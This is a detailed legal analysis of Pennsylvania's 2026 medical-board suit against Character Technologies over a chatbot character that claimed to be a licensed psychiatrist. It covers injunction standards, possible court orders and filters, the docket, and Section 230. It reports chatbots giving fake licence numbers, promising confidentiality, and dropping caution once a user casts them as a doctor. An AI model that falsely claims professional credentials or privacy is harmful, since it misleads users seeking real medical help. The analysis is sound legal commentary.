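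### What the Board left out

The petition contains no consumer-protection claim, although other states have relied on that kind of law. Kentucky's attorney general used it against Character Technologies. Florida's used it against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company promoted ChatGPT in a way that made people think it could diagnose them, according to McDermott. Texas's attorney general has been investigating whether Character.AI and Meta misled people by presenting chatbots as mental health tools. Pennsylvania's attorney general also has consumer-protection powers but is not the one suing, which is probably why the petition has no such claim.

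The Board does not ask for penalties either. A first violation of the Act is a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $2,000, up to six months in prison, or both. Later violations carry fines of $5,000 to $20,000 and up to a year in prison. The Board can also impose civil penalties after offering a hearing, but the section that allows them, as FindLaw reproduces it, covers a person who "practices" without a licence and does not mention holding forth. Going by Friedman's footnote, a case based on a false claim might not support a civil penalty. That may be one reason the Board asked only for an order, though its lawyers have not explained the choice.

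There is no malpractice claim either. It would need a patient whom bad care had injured, and the petition names none.

The case also doesn't involve federal medical-device law. A product intended for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a product's intended use by its design, its advertising and the statements made about it, as well as the company's own description. Cooley's lawyers believe the FDA already has enough authority to regulate chatbots that diagnose people, but that authority belongs to the FDA, not to a state medical board.

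### Laws written for chatbots

Some states have passed laws that avoid most of these difficulties. California's AB 489 prohibits AI systems from using terms that falsely imply they have a health care licence, according to Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen. Tennessee has a narrower ban on mental health titles, and Oregon has one on nursing titles. A court applying AB 489 to Emilie would not have to decide whether a 1985 phrase about holding forth can apply to software.

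Delaware's HB 191, which Cooley's lawyers discuss, is even more explicit. It bars a "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from practising medicine in the state or using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse", and prohibits anyone from giving such an entity a medical licence. Illinois, Nevada and Utah had already become the first states to regulate mental health chatbots, according to *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots* (Pluribus News, 2025).

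The company could cite these laws as evidence that the older ones don't cover chatbots, since otherwise the new ones would be unnecessary. The argument is not very strong, because legislatures often pass laws to remove doubt or add detail, and what Delaware did in 2026 is weak evidence of what Pennsylvania's legislature meant in 1985. Brown argues instead, in *No AI Law, No Problem*, a post for the law firm Duane Morris, that licensing laws are usually neutral about technology, so the lack of an AI statute leaves no gap. He may be right about the purpose of such laws, but he doesn't address who is speaking when a chatbot claims to be a doctor.

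Searches up to 6 December 2026 found several Pennsylvania bills on AI but no enacted state law aimed at chatbots that claim a medical licence. One, HB 1925, advanced out of a House committee on the day the administration announced the suit (KYW Newsradio, *AI health care regulation bill advances out of Pennsylvania House committee*). It would require health care providers to disclose their use of AI and keep humans in charge of important clinical and insurance decisions (News From The States, *Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot as state lawmakers wrestle with stricter regulations*, 2026).

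Another, HB 2006, would restrict chatbots' interactions with minors and penalise platforms that encourage self-harm or violence, according to MyChesCo's *Pennsylvania House Panel Advances AI Chatbot Safety Bill*. The Pennsylvania House Democrats say a third, HB 2100, would regulate counsellors' own use of AI. The state Senate has passed a separate chatbot bill, which the attorney general would enforce with civil penalties of up to $10,000. News From The States reported that it still needed House approval and the governor's signature. Judging by these descriptions, none of the four is mainly about false credentials, so even if they all passed, the Board might still have to rely on the 1985 Act for a case like Emilie's.

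## What order does the state want, and what must it prove to get one?

In their petition, the Pennsylvania Department of State's lawyers ask only for an order to "cease and desist" from unlawful practice, which would normally come at the end of the case. Four days after they filed it, the Shapiro Administration announced that the state "is seeking a preliminary injunction", which could bind the company much sooner, but the petition contains no request for one.

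Several accounts followed the announcement. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* reported that the suit itself asks for a preliminary injunction, and Dechert's lawyers described it similarly. White quoted only the "cease and desist" request. Route Fifty also attributed to the lawsuit a statement by Emilie that she could prescribe medication. That statement is not in the petition, so the article is weak evidence of what the lawyers filed.

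The Board may have made the request in a separate document. Rule 1532 of Pennsylvania's appellate rules lets a party apply for a preliminary injunction after filing a petition for review. For example, the petitioners in *Gass v. 52nd Judicial District, Lebanon County*, another Commonwealth Court case, filed an "Application for Special Relief in the Nature of a Preliminary Injunction". Searches up to 6 December 2026 found no such application from the Board and no report that quotes one, but the docket may contain one.

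It is also possible that the administration planned to file an application but never did, or that its press office used the term loosely. Loose usage seems a little less likely, because the announcement mentions "a preliminary injunction and a court order" as if they were separate.

The Board could still apply late in the case. POM of Pennsylvania, a gaming company, made an emergency application in December 2019 in a case from 2018 (Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania, 2023). The court can also rule quickly. In *Fick v. Evanchick*, Judge Ceisler (2022) ruled on an application six days after hearing it.

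### The test for a preliminary injunction

Pennsylvania courts set a demanding test for preliminary injunctions, since a judge who grants one restrains somebody before deciding who is right. Justice Nigro (2003), in *Summit Towne Centre, Inc. v. The Shoe Show of Rocky Mount, Inc*, listed six requirements. The party asking must show that:

1. the order is necessary to prevent immediate and irreparable harm that damages could not adequately compensate;
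2. refusing the order would cause more injury than granting it, and granting it would not substantially harm other interested parties;
3. the order would restore the situation that existed immediately before the alleged wrong;
4. its right to relief is clear and it is likely to win the case;
5. the order is reasonably suited to stopping the conduct;
6. the order would not harm the public interest.

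A party that fails on even one of them loses. The owner of a shopping centre in Erie County failed on several when it tried to make a shoe shop reopen. Its only witness predicted a "domino effect" on other shops but had no figures for lost sales or vacancies.

### Is breaking the law enough to prove harm?

The Board has not named an injured user, so it would probably rely on a 1947 taxi case, *Pennsylvania Pub. Util. Comm'n v. Israel*, to show irreparable harm. In that case, the state's utility regulator wanted to stop defendants from running taxis in Philadelphia without the required certificates. Judge Woodside, in the lower court, reasoned that when the legislature makes conduct unlawful, it has in effect declared it harmful to the public. "For one to continue such unlawful conduct constitutes irreparable injury," he wrote. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania affirmed his order based on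 his opinion. In *Commonwealth v. Coward* (1980), the Supreme Court held that where a statute forbids an activity, a court need only find that the activity took place.

The Board's case closely resembles *Israel*. In both, a state agency uses a power the legislature gave it to stop someone from doing something without official permission. Section 422.38 also helps the Board by not requiring it to show injury to any individual.

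Courts have limited the rule, but the limits matter more to other plaintiffs than to the state. In 1954 a county judge distinguished *Israel* in a dispute between two water companies, noting that the plaintiff in *Israel* was a regulator suing under a statute. Later courts have not always kept to that limit. In *Centennial Lending Group v. Seckel Capital* (2017), the Superior Court appeared willing to apply the rule to a private company's trade-secret claim if the company could prove a violation.

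That condition is the main difficulty for the Board. Woodside wrote that the right to an injunction was clear "under the undisputed facts", and the defendants in that case were plainly running taxis. Here, the Board and the company will probably agree about what Emilie wrote but disagree about whether the Act makes the company responsible for it. If the court doubts the Board's reading of the Act, the Board cannot rely on *Israel* in place of proof of harm.

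The rule also concerns someone who continues to break the law. One undated conversation is poor evidence of what the chatbots are doing months later, so the Board would be wise to repeat the test before any hearing.

If the court did not apply *Israel*, the Board would need evidence of actual or likely harm, but perhaps not very much. Justice Mundy (2025), in *CKHS, Inc. v. Prospect Medical Holdings, Inc.*, considered a company's plan to turn a general hospital into a behavioural health facility with no emergency care. The county's public health director testified, from 22 years of experience, that removing access to care almost always worsens a community's health. She had done no study and collected no data. The Commonwealth Court found this too speculative, but the Supreme Court reversed and rejected a general requirement of "concrete evidence".

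A doctor could give similar evidence about chatbots. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told Spotlight PA that she doubts disclaimers get through to users. She also co-authored a study in which physicians judged common language models' diagnoses accurate about 76% of the time. She put the error rate at more than double an average doctor's. But the Board's complaint is about false credentials rather than wrong diagnoses, so the Board would still need someone to explain why a patient who believes a chatbot is licensed is more likely to act on its mistakes or put off seeing a real doctor.

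### The other requirements

How strong the Board's case must be depends on which test the court uses. Nigro wrote that the party seeking the order must be "likely to prevail on the merits". In *SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania v. Commonwealth* (2014), the Supreme Court required only that the case raise substantial legal questions. The Board very probably meets this easier test, since whether a company holds forth through its chatbot is plainly a substantial question. Whether it meets Nigro's test is much less certain, because no Pennsylvania court seems to have answered the chatbot question.

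When the court compares the harm on each side, Character Technologies could give a figure for the cost of building and running a filter. In *Summit Towne*, the shoe shop gave an uncontested figure of at least $394,819 for reopening costs and losses, and the landlord had no competing figure. The Board could answer that a narrow order would cost little and that the company does not need claims like Emilie's for its business. The company's finances have changed since May, so even a modest cost might now carry more weight.

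Delay may hurt the Board. Nigro allowed the trial judge to count the cost of reopening the shop partly because the landlord had waited more than six weeks after learning of the closure plan. He quoted the maxim that "equity aids the vigilant". If the Board first applied for a preliminary injunction now, seven months after suing, the company would surely ask why it had become urgent. The Board could fairly reply, under *Israel*, that each new false claim harms the public, but a judge might still wonder why it waited.

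In *Roberts v. School District of Scranton* (1975), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania described the status quo as the last peaceable and "lawful" state of affairs before the dispute. The company might argue that an order to remove Emilie would change the status quo rather than preserve it, because the character was already online when the Board sued. This argument is weak because, if the Board is right about the Act, a site where characters claim medical licences was never lawful.

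The Board can cite doctors' support to argue that an order would serve the public interest. In *PAMED Supports Commonwealth Lawsuit to Protect Patients from Misleading AI Medical Bots* (2026), the Pennsylvania Medical Society commended the governor for bringing the suit. Doctors are not neutral, because they have an interest in protecting their title, but they are well placed to see what happens to patients who rely on bad advice. In *Israel*, Woodside saw no merit in the idea that breaking the law could benefit the public. The company's better argument is that an order could damage the public interest if it removed a lot of lawful, harmless role-play along with the false claims, even if the false claims have no value.

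The Commonwealth Court's ruling on a preliminary injunction would be hard to overturn, whichever way it went. Mundy explained that an appeal court looks only for "apparently reasonable grounds" and does not weigh the evidence again. The main exception is a preliminary injunction that compels someone to act, which Nigro called a remedy for "the rarest of cases". The Board therefore has a practical reason to ask the court to forbid a type of claim and let the company work out how to prevent it, rather than order it to build a particular filter.

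### A permanent injunction

The Board would have less to prove to get a permanent injunction at the end of the case. In *Buffalo Township v. Jones* (2002), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a party seeking one must have a clear right to relief and no adequate remedy in damages, but need not show irreparable harm or urgency. Damages would not help the Board, which has lost no money, so the dispute would be almost entirely about what the Act means.

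Under § 422.38, once a court has determined that someone engaged in unlawful practice, "the court shall enjoin him from so practicing" until he has a licence. A judge can usually refuse an injunction even after finding a violation, for instance because the violation was trivial or has stopped. The word "shall" suggests that a judge in this case would have to grant one after finding unlawful practice.

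The company could argue that the legislature preserved the court's ordinary discretion, because an earlier sentence in the same section provides that unlawful practice "may be enjoined" and a later one provides that the procedure is the same as "in any other injunction suit". I expect the Board would win this argument, because the sentences can easily be read together: the Board may ask for an order, the court follows its usual procedure, and it must issue the order if it finds a violation.

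But "shall" applies only after that finding, so it gives the Board no right to a preliminary injunction. The mandatory language requires the court to stop a person from "so practicing" but doesn't specify how to word the order. It would not help the Board if the court decided that falsely claiming to hold a licence is not practice.

### What could the order say?

The petition's wording would make a poor order. It would forbid the company to practise medicine unlawfully, which the statute already does, and the company presumably maintains that it has never practised medicine. A Pennsylvania court can punish someone for contempt only if the order made clear what it forbade.

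Public accounts of the suit also differ on what the state wants to stop. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) describes the suit as an attempt to "shut down a chatbot". The Shapiro Administration wants to stop characters from posing as licensed professionals and giving medical advice. The legal blog Health Law Advisor interprets the suit as an attempt to bar characters that "purport to be health care professionals", but the state's lawyers used those words to describe the site, not in their request to the court.

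The decree in *Israel* is a useful model because it listed specific acts. It barred the defendants from running vehicles marked "taxicab" or "cab", from holding out a taxi service to the public, and from permitting others to use their vehicles that way. An order against Character Technologies could likewise cover the words characters use, the claims they make and what the company permits.

An order to remove Emilie would require the company to delete one character and perhaps block close copies. Almost no fiction would be lost, and anyone could check whether the company had obeyed. But the order would achieve very little. A user could rewrite Emilie's seven-word public description in a minute under another name, and the investigator's search for "psychiatry" also found many other characters. An order this narrow would probably not be "reasonably suited" to stopping the conduct.

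The order might bar characters from stating or implying that they are licensed or registered to practise medicine. No character can be, so the company would never need to work out whether a claim was true. It could train or instruct its model not to make such claims, and use a second program to check each reply before the user sees it.

A filter would have to recognise any claim to hold a licence, however the model phrased it. Checking licence numbers would not be enough, because Emilie's "PS306189" and the "12345" that Dr. Jenna gave on Talkie have no format in common, and "I actually am licensed in PA" contains no number. A filter that blocked only invalid numbers would also let through a real doctor's number, which is the most dangerous case. A chatbot gave one out, if the WNEP headline on the Shapiro Administration's list of news coverage is right.

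Spotlight PA's test suggests that this is feasible but not automatic. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to have a licence, but Replika's character was cautious only until the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user's description of a character may therefore override a general instruction to the model, so the company would have to test its safeguards on characters that users have already set up as doctors.

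Role-play would lose little. A surgeon in a hospital drama could still operate, argue with colleagues and be called "Doctor", but the filter would catch an impostor who boasts of a fake licence. The court could reduce that loss by allowing the claim if the site immediately added a notice, outside the story, that no character holds a medical licence. It is uncertain whether such a notice would satisfy the Act, since the company already says that its general disclaimers serve the same purpose.

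This order would be fairly precise, but it might not cover all of Emilie's statements. It would clearly cover the claims to a Pennsylvania licence and to registration in Britain. It would probably not cover "Doctor of psychiatry", and it's unclear whether it would cover "within my remit as a Doctor". The Board might therefore want the order to cover titles as well, at least when a user asks for help with real symptoms, but a filter can't easily distinguish a real patient from someone playing one.

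Errors are a harder problem because a language model's replies vary and no filter catches everything. Under a flat ban, one error among millions of conversations would put the company in breach, though it would have some protection because contempt generally requires a deliberate breach. The court could instead order reasonable measures, regular testing and a deadline for fixing failures. That would be fairer, but the parties might spend years arguing about what is reasonable, and an order to test and repair looks more like the compulsion that Nigro warned about.

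**One possible order would bar every character that purports to be a health professional.** The company would have to screen the names and descriptions of more than eighteen million characters, as well as new characters and changes that emerge during a chat. A search for "psychiatrist" or "nurse" would find the obvious cases. It would be much harder to decide whether to bar Dr Watson, a medieval plague doctor, a healer in a fantasy game, or a professor with a PhD. The order would also remove most medical dramas and some useful role-play, such as a nervous patient rehearsing what to ask at an appointment.

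"Purport" and "health care professional" are also vague words for an order whose violation could be punished as contempt. The order would probably exceed the Board's powers too, because § 422.38 covers medicine and other work that requires a licence from this Board, while other boards license nurses and psychologists. Some state legislatures have addressed part of this wider problem by banning AI therapy chatbots. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Pennsylvania is not among them, and its courts may be reluctant to read a 1985 licensing statute as imposing something broader than a therapy ban.

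**The court could limit any of the other orders to Pennsylvania.** The Board alleges unlawful practice in Pennsylvania, and the investigator was in Harrisburg, but the request at the end of the petition doesn't mention a place. The decree in *Israel* covered Philadelphia and the rest of the state. A similar limit here would answer the objection that one state's medical board was setting rules for users in Ohio or France.

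The company would then have to know where its users are. An internet address gives a rough location, but a virtual private network can disguise it, and people near a state border may appear on the wrong side. The order would also need to specify whether it protects Pennsylvania residents travelling elsewhere or anyone in the state. Physical presence seems the better choice, because it fits the investigator's test and wouldn't require the company to collect home addresses.

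If the court banned only licence claims, the company might find it cheaper to apply one filter everywhere than to maintain two versions of the site, since few users elsewhere would miss the claims. If the court banned all medical characters, the company would have a strong reason to remove them only in Pennsylvania, and users there would have an equally strong reason to hide their location.

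## What has happened in court and on the platform since May 2026?

Searches of public sources up to 6 December 2026 found only one document from the case, the 1 May petition with its attachments, and no report of what has happened to Emilie.

### The public record of No. 220 MD 2026

The table lists the steps the case could have gone through by now. "None found" means that nothing turned up in the searches, but the court's docket may hold filings that nobody has reported.

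| Step | Date | Document or search result |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | 1 May 2026, 3:16 pm | Petition, with the court's filing stamp |
| Service on the company | 1 May 2026 | Certificate of service |
| Lawyers for the Board | 1 May 2026 | Signature page of the petition |
| Lawyers for the company | Unknown | No entry of appearance found |
| Answer or preliminary objections | Due around 1 June 2026 | None found |
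| Request for a preliminary injunction | Announced 5 May 2026 | No application found |
| Move to federal court | Unknown | No notice of removal found |
| Briefs and hearings | Unknown | None found |
| Orders and opinions | Unknown | None found |
| Notice of the company's bankruptcy | Company filed for bankruptcy 12 October 2026 | None found in this case |
| Withdrawal or settlement | Unknown | None found |

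Carolyn DeLaurentis, chief counsel at the Pennsylvania Department of State, signed the petition with two prosecuting attorneys, Todd Kriner and Patrick Greene. In the certificate of service, DeLaurentis stated that she sent the petition by certified mail to the company's main office in California and to its registered agent in Delaware, a firm that accepts legal papers on its behalf. She also certified personal service on the agent. The company is unlikely to argue that it did not know about the suit, since it was answering reporters' questions about it four days later.

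Some of the gaps in the table are better evidence than others that nothing happened. An order against the company would be hard to miss, because the governor's office promoted the suit as the first of its kind and would have every reason to announce a win. The law firms that wrote about the case would probably have covered a dismissal too. Routine filings get much less attention, so the company may well have filed preliminary objections in June without anyone outside the case writing about it.

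Lawyers at Cooley, writing in June, and at Dechert, writing after 26 May, reported no ruling in the case. The newest decisions in the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania's *Court Opinions and Postings*, dated 4 December, are in other cases. That is weak evidence that nothing has happened in this one, since a list of opinions can omit a short procedural order or a private agreement.

The company's January settlement with the Florida mother, which Google also joined, came four months before the Board sued and is unrelated to Pennsylvania's claim. In October, the state attorneys general described the Board's action in a notice to the bankruptcy court. Bot Mutiny's account of that notice mentions no settlement between the Board and the company, which is weak evidence that the case was still open then. Pennsylvania's attorney general signed the notice, but he does not represent the Board in this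 case, so his signature is little evidence about any talks between the Board and the company.

A settlement could leave the company some room to operate. Cooley's lawyers point to Utah, where a mental health app called ElizaChat follows terms agreed with the state in exchange for regulatory flexibility. Pennsylvania could accept a similar agreement, such as a promise to block chatbots' claims to hold a licence and test whether the block works, but no source reports that either side has proposed one.

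### The usual path of such a case

The notice at the front of the petition gave the company thirty days after service to respond. If its agent received the papers on 1 May, the thirtieth day was Sunday 31 May, so the deadline would have been Monday 1 June. Lawyers often agree to extend such deadlines. The company probably responded in some form, because a defendant that ignores the deadline risks a default judgment.

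The company could respond in two main ways. It could file an answer, admitting or denying the petition's facts one by one and adding its defences. Or it could first file preliminary objections, asking the court to throw out some or all of the case. If it objected that the petition makes no valid legal claim, the court would assume that the petition's facts are true. The company could therefore accept for the sake of argument that Emilie gave a false licence number, and still argue that the Medical Practice Act does not make it responsible for what Emilie said.

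Preliminary objections can also raise more technical problems. The company might argue that a Pennsylvania court has no power over a Delaware corporation based in California. That argument would be hard to win, because the state's lawyers allege that the company markets its service nationwide, including to Pennsylvanians, and the investigator used it in Harrisburg. A better objection might be that the petition gives no date for his conversation with Emilie, since Pennsylvania's rules require a party to state times and places specifically. But the Board could fix that by amending the petition, so the objection would only delay the case and give the company some useful detail.

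If the court rejected the objections, the company would have to file an answer, and the two sides would exchange evidence. A judge would decide the case without a jury. Either side could also ask the court to rule without a trial by arguing that its right to win was clear. That might suit this case, because the parties may disagree much more about the law than about what Emilie said.

A request for a preliminary injunction can proceed at the same time, but the court usually hears full arguments on the law during its regular sessions. *In Re* (2025), the order that sets the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania's calendar, schedules no sessions between 18 June and 14 September 2026. If the company filed objections around 1 June, September was probably the earliest realistic date for argument. The October session began the day after the company filed for bankruptcy, and another followed in Pittsburgh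 from 16 to 20 November. The last session of the year runs from 14 to 18 December in Harrisburg. Searches found no record of this case being listed for any of these sessions. The court can also decide objections from the written briefs alone.

The company could have tried to move the case to federal court, generally within thirty days of receiving the petition, but its argument would have been weak. The Board's only claim is under state law, and a state is not a citizen under the rule that lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states. A federal defence such as Section 230 does not normally allow a state case to move to federal court either. We can therefore infer little about the company's strategy if it stayed in state court.

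The losing side could appeal a final decision to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court as of right because the case started in the Commonwealth Court. The Supreme Court can choose whether to hear most other appeals from that court. A party can also appeal an order granting or refusing a preliminary injunction without waiting for a final decision, and usually has thirty days to do so. If the court rejected the company's preliminary objections, the company generally could not appeal right away, so the Supreme Court might not consider the company's reading of the Act until the rest of the case was over.

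### The company's answer to the press

The company's only known response to the suit is what it told journalists. The Associated Press' *Shapiro admin alleges company's AI chatbots illegally pose as doctors* reports that the company did not reply to an inquiry on Monday 4 May. The next day, when the governor's office announced the suit, the company declined to comment on the case but sent several news organisations statements about its product.

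Character Technologies told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it had taken "robust steps", including "prominent disclaimers", to make clear that user-created characters are fictional and meant for entertainment and role-play. The Associated Press report in Newsday also quotes the company as saying that everything characters say "should be treated as fiction", and mentions its warning against relying on them for professional advice. The spokesperson told White that the platform had disclaimers before the lawsuit. The company also said that its "highest priority" was users' safety and well-being.

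These reports mention that users create the characters, but they do not quote the company as saying that users are therefore responsible for what the characters say. They also do not report that the company disputed the conversation with Emilie, defended the licence number or promised any changes. Any silence on these points is not an admission, since companies often avoid discussing the facts of a pending case.

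Derek Leben, who teaches ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, gave some support to the company's emphasis on fiction. He told the Associated Press that Character.AI might face different ethical questions from ChatGPT or Claude because it explicitly markets itself as a fictional role-playing site. He also thought the suit raised a new question about whether chatbots can practise medicine.

Law firms have since described the company's position in more legal terms. Cooley's lawyers write that the company "contests the suit", but their source is a news article from 7 May. Dechert's lawyers say the company argues that users who know a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it, but they do not cite a court filing. This argument would be more useful against a patient suing over bad advice, because the Board does not claim that anyone relied on Emilie. The company may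 have made a different argument in court, or none yet.

### Did the disclaimers change?

There is no good evidence that they did. The company says the disclaimers were on the platform before 1 May, but none of the reports gives the date they first appeared. In June, Spotlight PA listed Character.AI among the sites with prominent labels warning that anything the AI says is fiction and only entertainment. Some of the other sites put similar warnings in their initial terms of service, where users are probably less likely to read them.

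The June labels carried much the same message that the company had described in May, but their wording, size or placement could have changed. Searches found no published comparison of the site before and after the suit, and no report of a notice telling users that none of the characters holds a medical licence.

It is also unclear which warnings the investigator saw. Cooley's lawyers describe the warning against relying on characters for professional advice as an addition to the general notice that characters are fictional, while the Associated Press describes both as parts of the same disclaimers. If the professional-advice warning appears only in some chats, the company would need to show that it appeared in the chat with Emilie. A screenshot from the investigator or the company's records could presumably settle this.

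### What happened to Emilie?

Nobody seems to have reported whether the company removed Emilie, changed its description or stopped it from claiming a licence. Smith tested another character on the day the suit became public, which was too early to show how the company responded. Searches up to 6 December found no later published test of whether characters on the site still claim medical licences.

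Weak evidence suggests that characters posing as professionals remained on the platform. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), an announcement from 14 October, describes characters that "present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors". Bot Mutiny reports that the coalition of 40 attorneys general also wanted any buyer to remove characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys. This request would be a little odd if the company had already removed them all. But several of the states began investigating after a 2024 lawsuit, so their evidence may be old, and they might want a binding promise even if the characters were gone.

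A test by two consumer groups could also easily predate the Board's suit. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) describes a therapist character that told testers from the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America that what they shared "stays just between you and me". Jones takes the example from the attorneys general's notice and doesn't date the test, but the Consumer Federation of America was already complaining about therapy characters on the site in June 2025. The promise of privacy is troubling, but it is a different false claim from the one about a medical licence.

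The company has also cut costs by "post-training open-weight models" for its characters instead of developing its own from scratch, according to a declaration to the bankruptcy court by its chief executive, Colin Adams. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises 404 Media's report on the declaration. An open-weight model is one that other companies can download and run. Post-training is further training that shapes how a model responds, and a company can use it to teach a model not to claim a medical licence.

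This makes it harder to interpret any new test. The reports do not date the switch or identify the model that produced Emilie's replies to the investigator. If Emilie refused to give a licence number today, the reason could be a new safeguard, a different model or randomness in the chatbot's answers. If it still gave one, that would be stronger evidence against the company, because the problem would have continued through seven months of public attention and possibly a change of model.

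### Under-18s and other safety changes

The best-known change to the platform happened before this case began. Lauren Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that in 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The Associated Press dates the ban to the autumn, some months before Shapiro announced Pennsylvania's task force. The company said the ban was part of an effort to make the platform safer for teenagers. It also had other reasons to act, including a Federal Trade Commission inquiry opened in 2025 into how it and six other chatbot providers monitor harm to children and teenagers.

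The change barred minors from open-ended chat, though some accounts describe it too broadly as a ban on minors using the chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the notice from the attorneys general, they complained that the change does not cover a feature called Stories and affects only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, and that young people can get around it. They also pointed out that the company, or a buyer, could reverse it at any time.

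Earlier in 2026, the company outlined more safety measures meant to direct users who mention suicide or self-harm to support, strengthen the monitoring of conversations, and let users block one another. Giella does not link these measures to the Pennsylvania suit or report that any of them deals with false credentials. Better monitoring could catch a character claiming a medical licence, but only if the company was looking for such claims.

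Character Technologies already had reason to look for characters posing as professionals before Pennsylvania sued. In December 2025, attorneys general from 39 states and Washington, D.C., wrote to it and twelve other technology companies about misleading chatbot messages, the Associated Press reports. They warned that "it is illegal to provide mental health advice without a license". A new safeguard against such characters could therefore be a response to that letter, and its introduction after May would not be enough to show that the Board's suit prompted it.

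Searches found no change that Character Technologies has linked to the Pennsylvania suit, but its competitor Replika has said it acted on concerns raised in the suit.

Character.AI was still operating when the company announced the winning bidder on 2 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, Adams said that users' safety had "remained a priority" and that the new owner was "committed to upholding those standards". He did not say whether those standards include stopping characters from claiming to be doctors.

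## Could free speech or Section 230 defeat the suit?

Nobody has reported Character Technologies raising either defence in Pennsylvania, though both are open to it. Its only known response is its comments to reporters about fiction and disclaimers. In TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI*, Jordan Cohen, a healthcare lawyer at Akerman with no role in the case, predicts that the company will rely on Section 230. Its record elsewhere points more towards free speech, which it put first when a mother sued it in Florida.

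The two defences are in tension because Section 230 applies only if somebody else supplied the words, while a free speech defence is most natural for a company that stands behind its own words. A defendant may plead inconsistent defences, but a judge will probably notice the inconsistency.

### Section 230 and Emilie's two texts

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when a typical dispute concerned a defamatory post on a message board. It stops courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider", and it overrides conflicting state law. To use it, the company would have to establish three things:

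1. it provides an interactive computer service, such as a website or an app;
2. the Board's claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information;
3. someone else provided that information.

The first is easy, but the second depends on which of the Board's two accounts of the company's role a court accepts. The Pennsylvania Department of State's lawyers first said the company broke the law "by allowing" a character to pose as a doctor. Pleading that account was a risk because it resembles a complaint about failing to moderate a website, the kind Section 230 most reliably blocks. The other account is that the company itself practised medicine "through the use of" its AI system, which would make the claim about the company's own conduct.

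The third requirement matters most. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same text, and a service that is partly responsible loses its protection for that text.

A user, rather than the company, probably wrote Emilie's public description, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient". The site stored it and showed it to others, much as a message board would. If the Board's case rested on those seven words, the company would have a good Section 230 defence. It would still have to show that a user wrote them, because the petition does not identify who created Emilie. The company might therefore be unable to win on this point through preliminary objections, when the court looks mainly at the petition.

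The company would find it much harder to argue that the licence number came from someone else. No user is known to have typed "PS306189". In a footnote, the state's lawyers describe the model as a network that "generates content autonomously in response to inputs or prompts". The user's description may have made a false licence number more likely, but the company would still have to persuade the court that its own software was not even partly responsible for creating the number.

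A federal appeals court drew a similar distinction within a single website in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site made people looking for a flatmate state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match them. It also gave them an empty box for comments. The court denied Section 230 protection for the compulsory questions, because the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content, but upheld it for what users wrote in the box. Following that decision, courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Emilie's description is like the text in the comments box, but the model supplied the false licence, which is what the Board says is unlawful.

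The company's best reply is that its model is a neutral tool. When a user asks for a psychiatrist, the model produces what a psychiatrist might say, as it would for any other character, and it learned to do so from text that other people wrote. *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019) gives this reply some support. Dishonest locksmiths had put misleading location details online, and search engines turned those details into map pins. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Section 230 protected the search engines because they had used neutral software to present other people's information in a different form.

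But a map pin still represents a location that a locksmith supplied, however vaguely, while Emilie's creator is not known to have supplied anything that PS306189 represents. The company also has more influence over its chatbot's output than a search engine has over a locksmith's address. Cohen points to fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and system prompts (a company's standing instructions to its model), both of which can limit what a chatbot says.

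Emilie's creator could still have written more than the public saw. According to the complaint in the Florida case, users enter a name, a description and a "definition" when they create a character. If Emilie's definition stated that she was licensed in Pennsylvania, the company could fairly attribute that claim to the creator. It could make the same argument about the number PS306189 only if the creator's instructions included it.

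Others have doubted that Section 230 covers generated text. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that an AI system which writes poetry goes beyond selecting or organising other people's content. The law's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Neither a judge's remark at a hearing nor a sponsor's later opinion binds a court, but both views are consistent with the law's words "in whole or in part".

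The Board could not avoid Section 230 by asking only for an order and no money, because the statute bars inconsistent state causes of action as well as liability. Pennsylvania could not solve the problem by amending its Act either, because a state cannot override a federal statute. Congress could solve it, and a bill that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in March 2026 would prohibit companies from implying that a chatbot holds a professional licence, according to Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026).

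### Does Anderson v. TikTok help the Board?

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, has taken an unusually narrow view of Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the mother of ten-year-old Nylah Anderson sued after Nylah died trying a choking "challenge" from a video that TikTok's algorithm had shown her. Although a user had made the video, the court allowed the mother's claims about the recommendation to proceed because it regarded the algorithm's selection as TikTok's own speech.

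The Third Circuit reasoned that choosing somebody else's video can be a company's own speech. Writing a new sentence should qualify more easily, so the Board could argue that Emilie's replies fall well outside Section 230.

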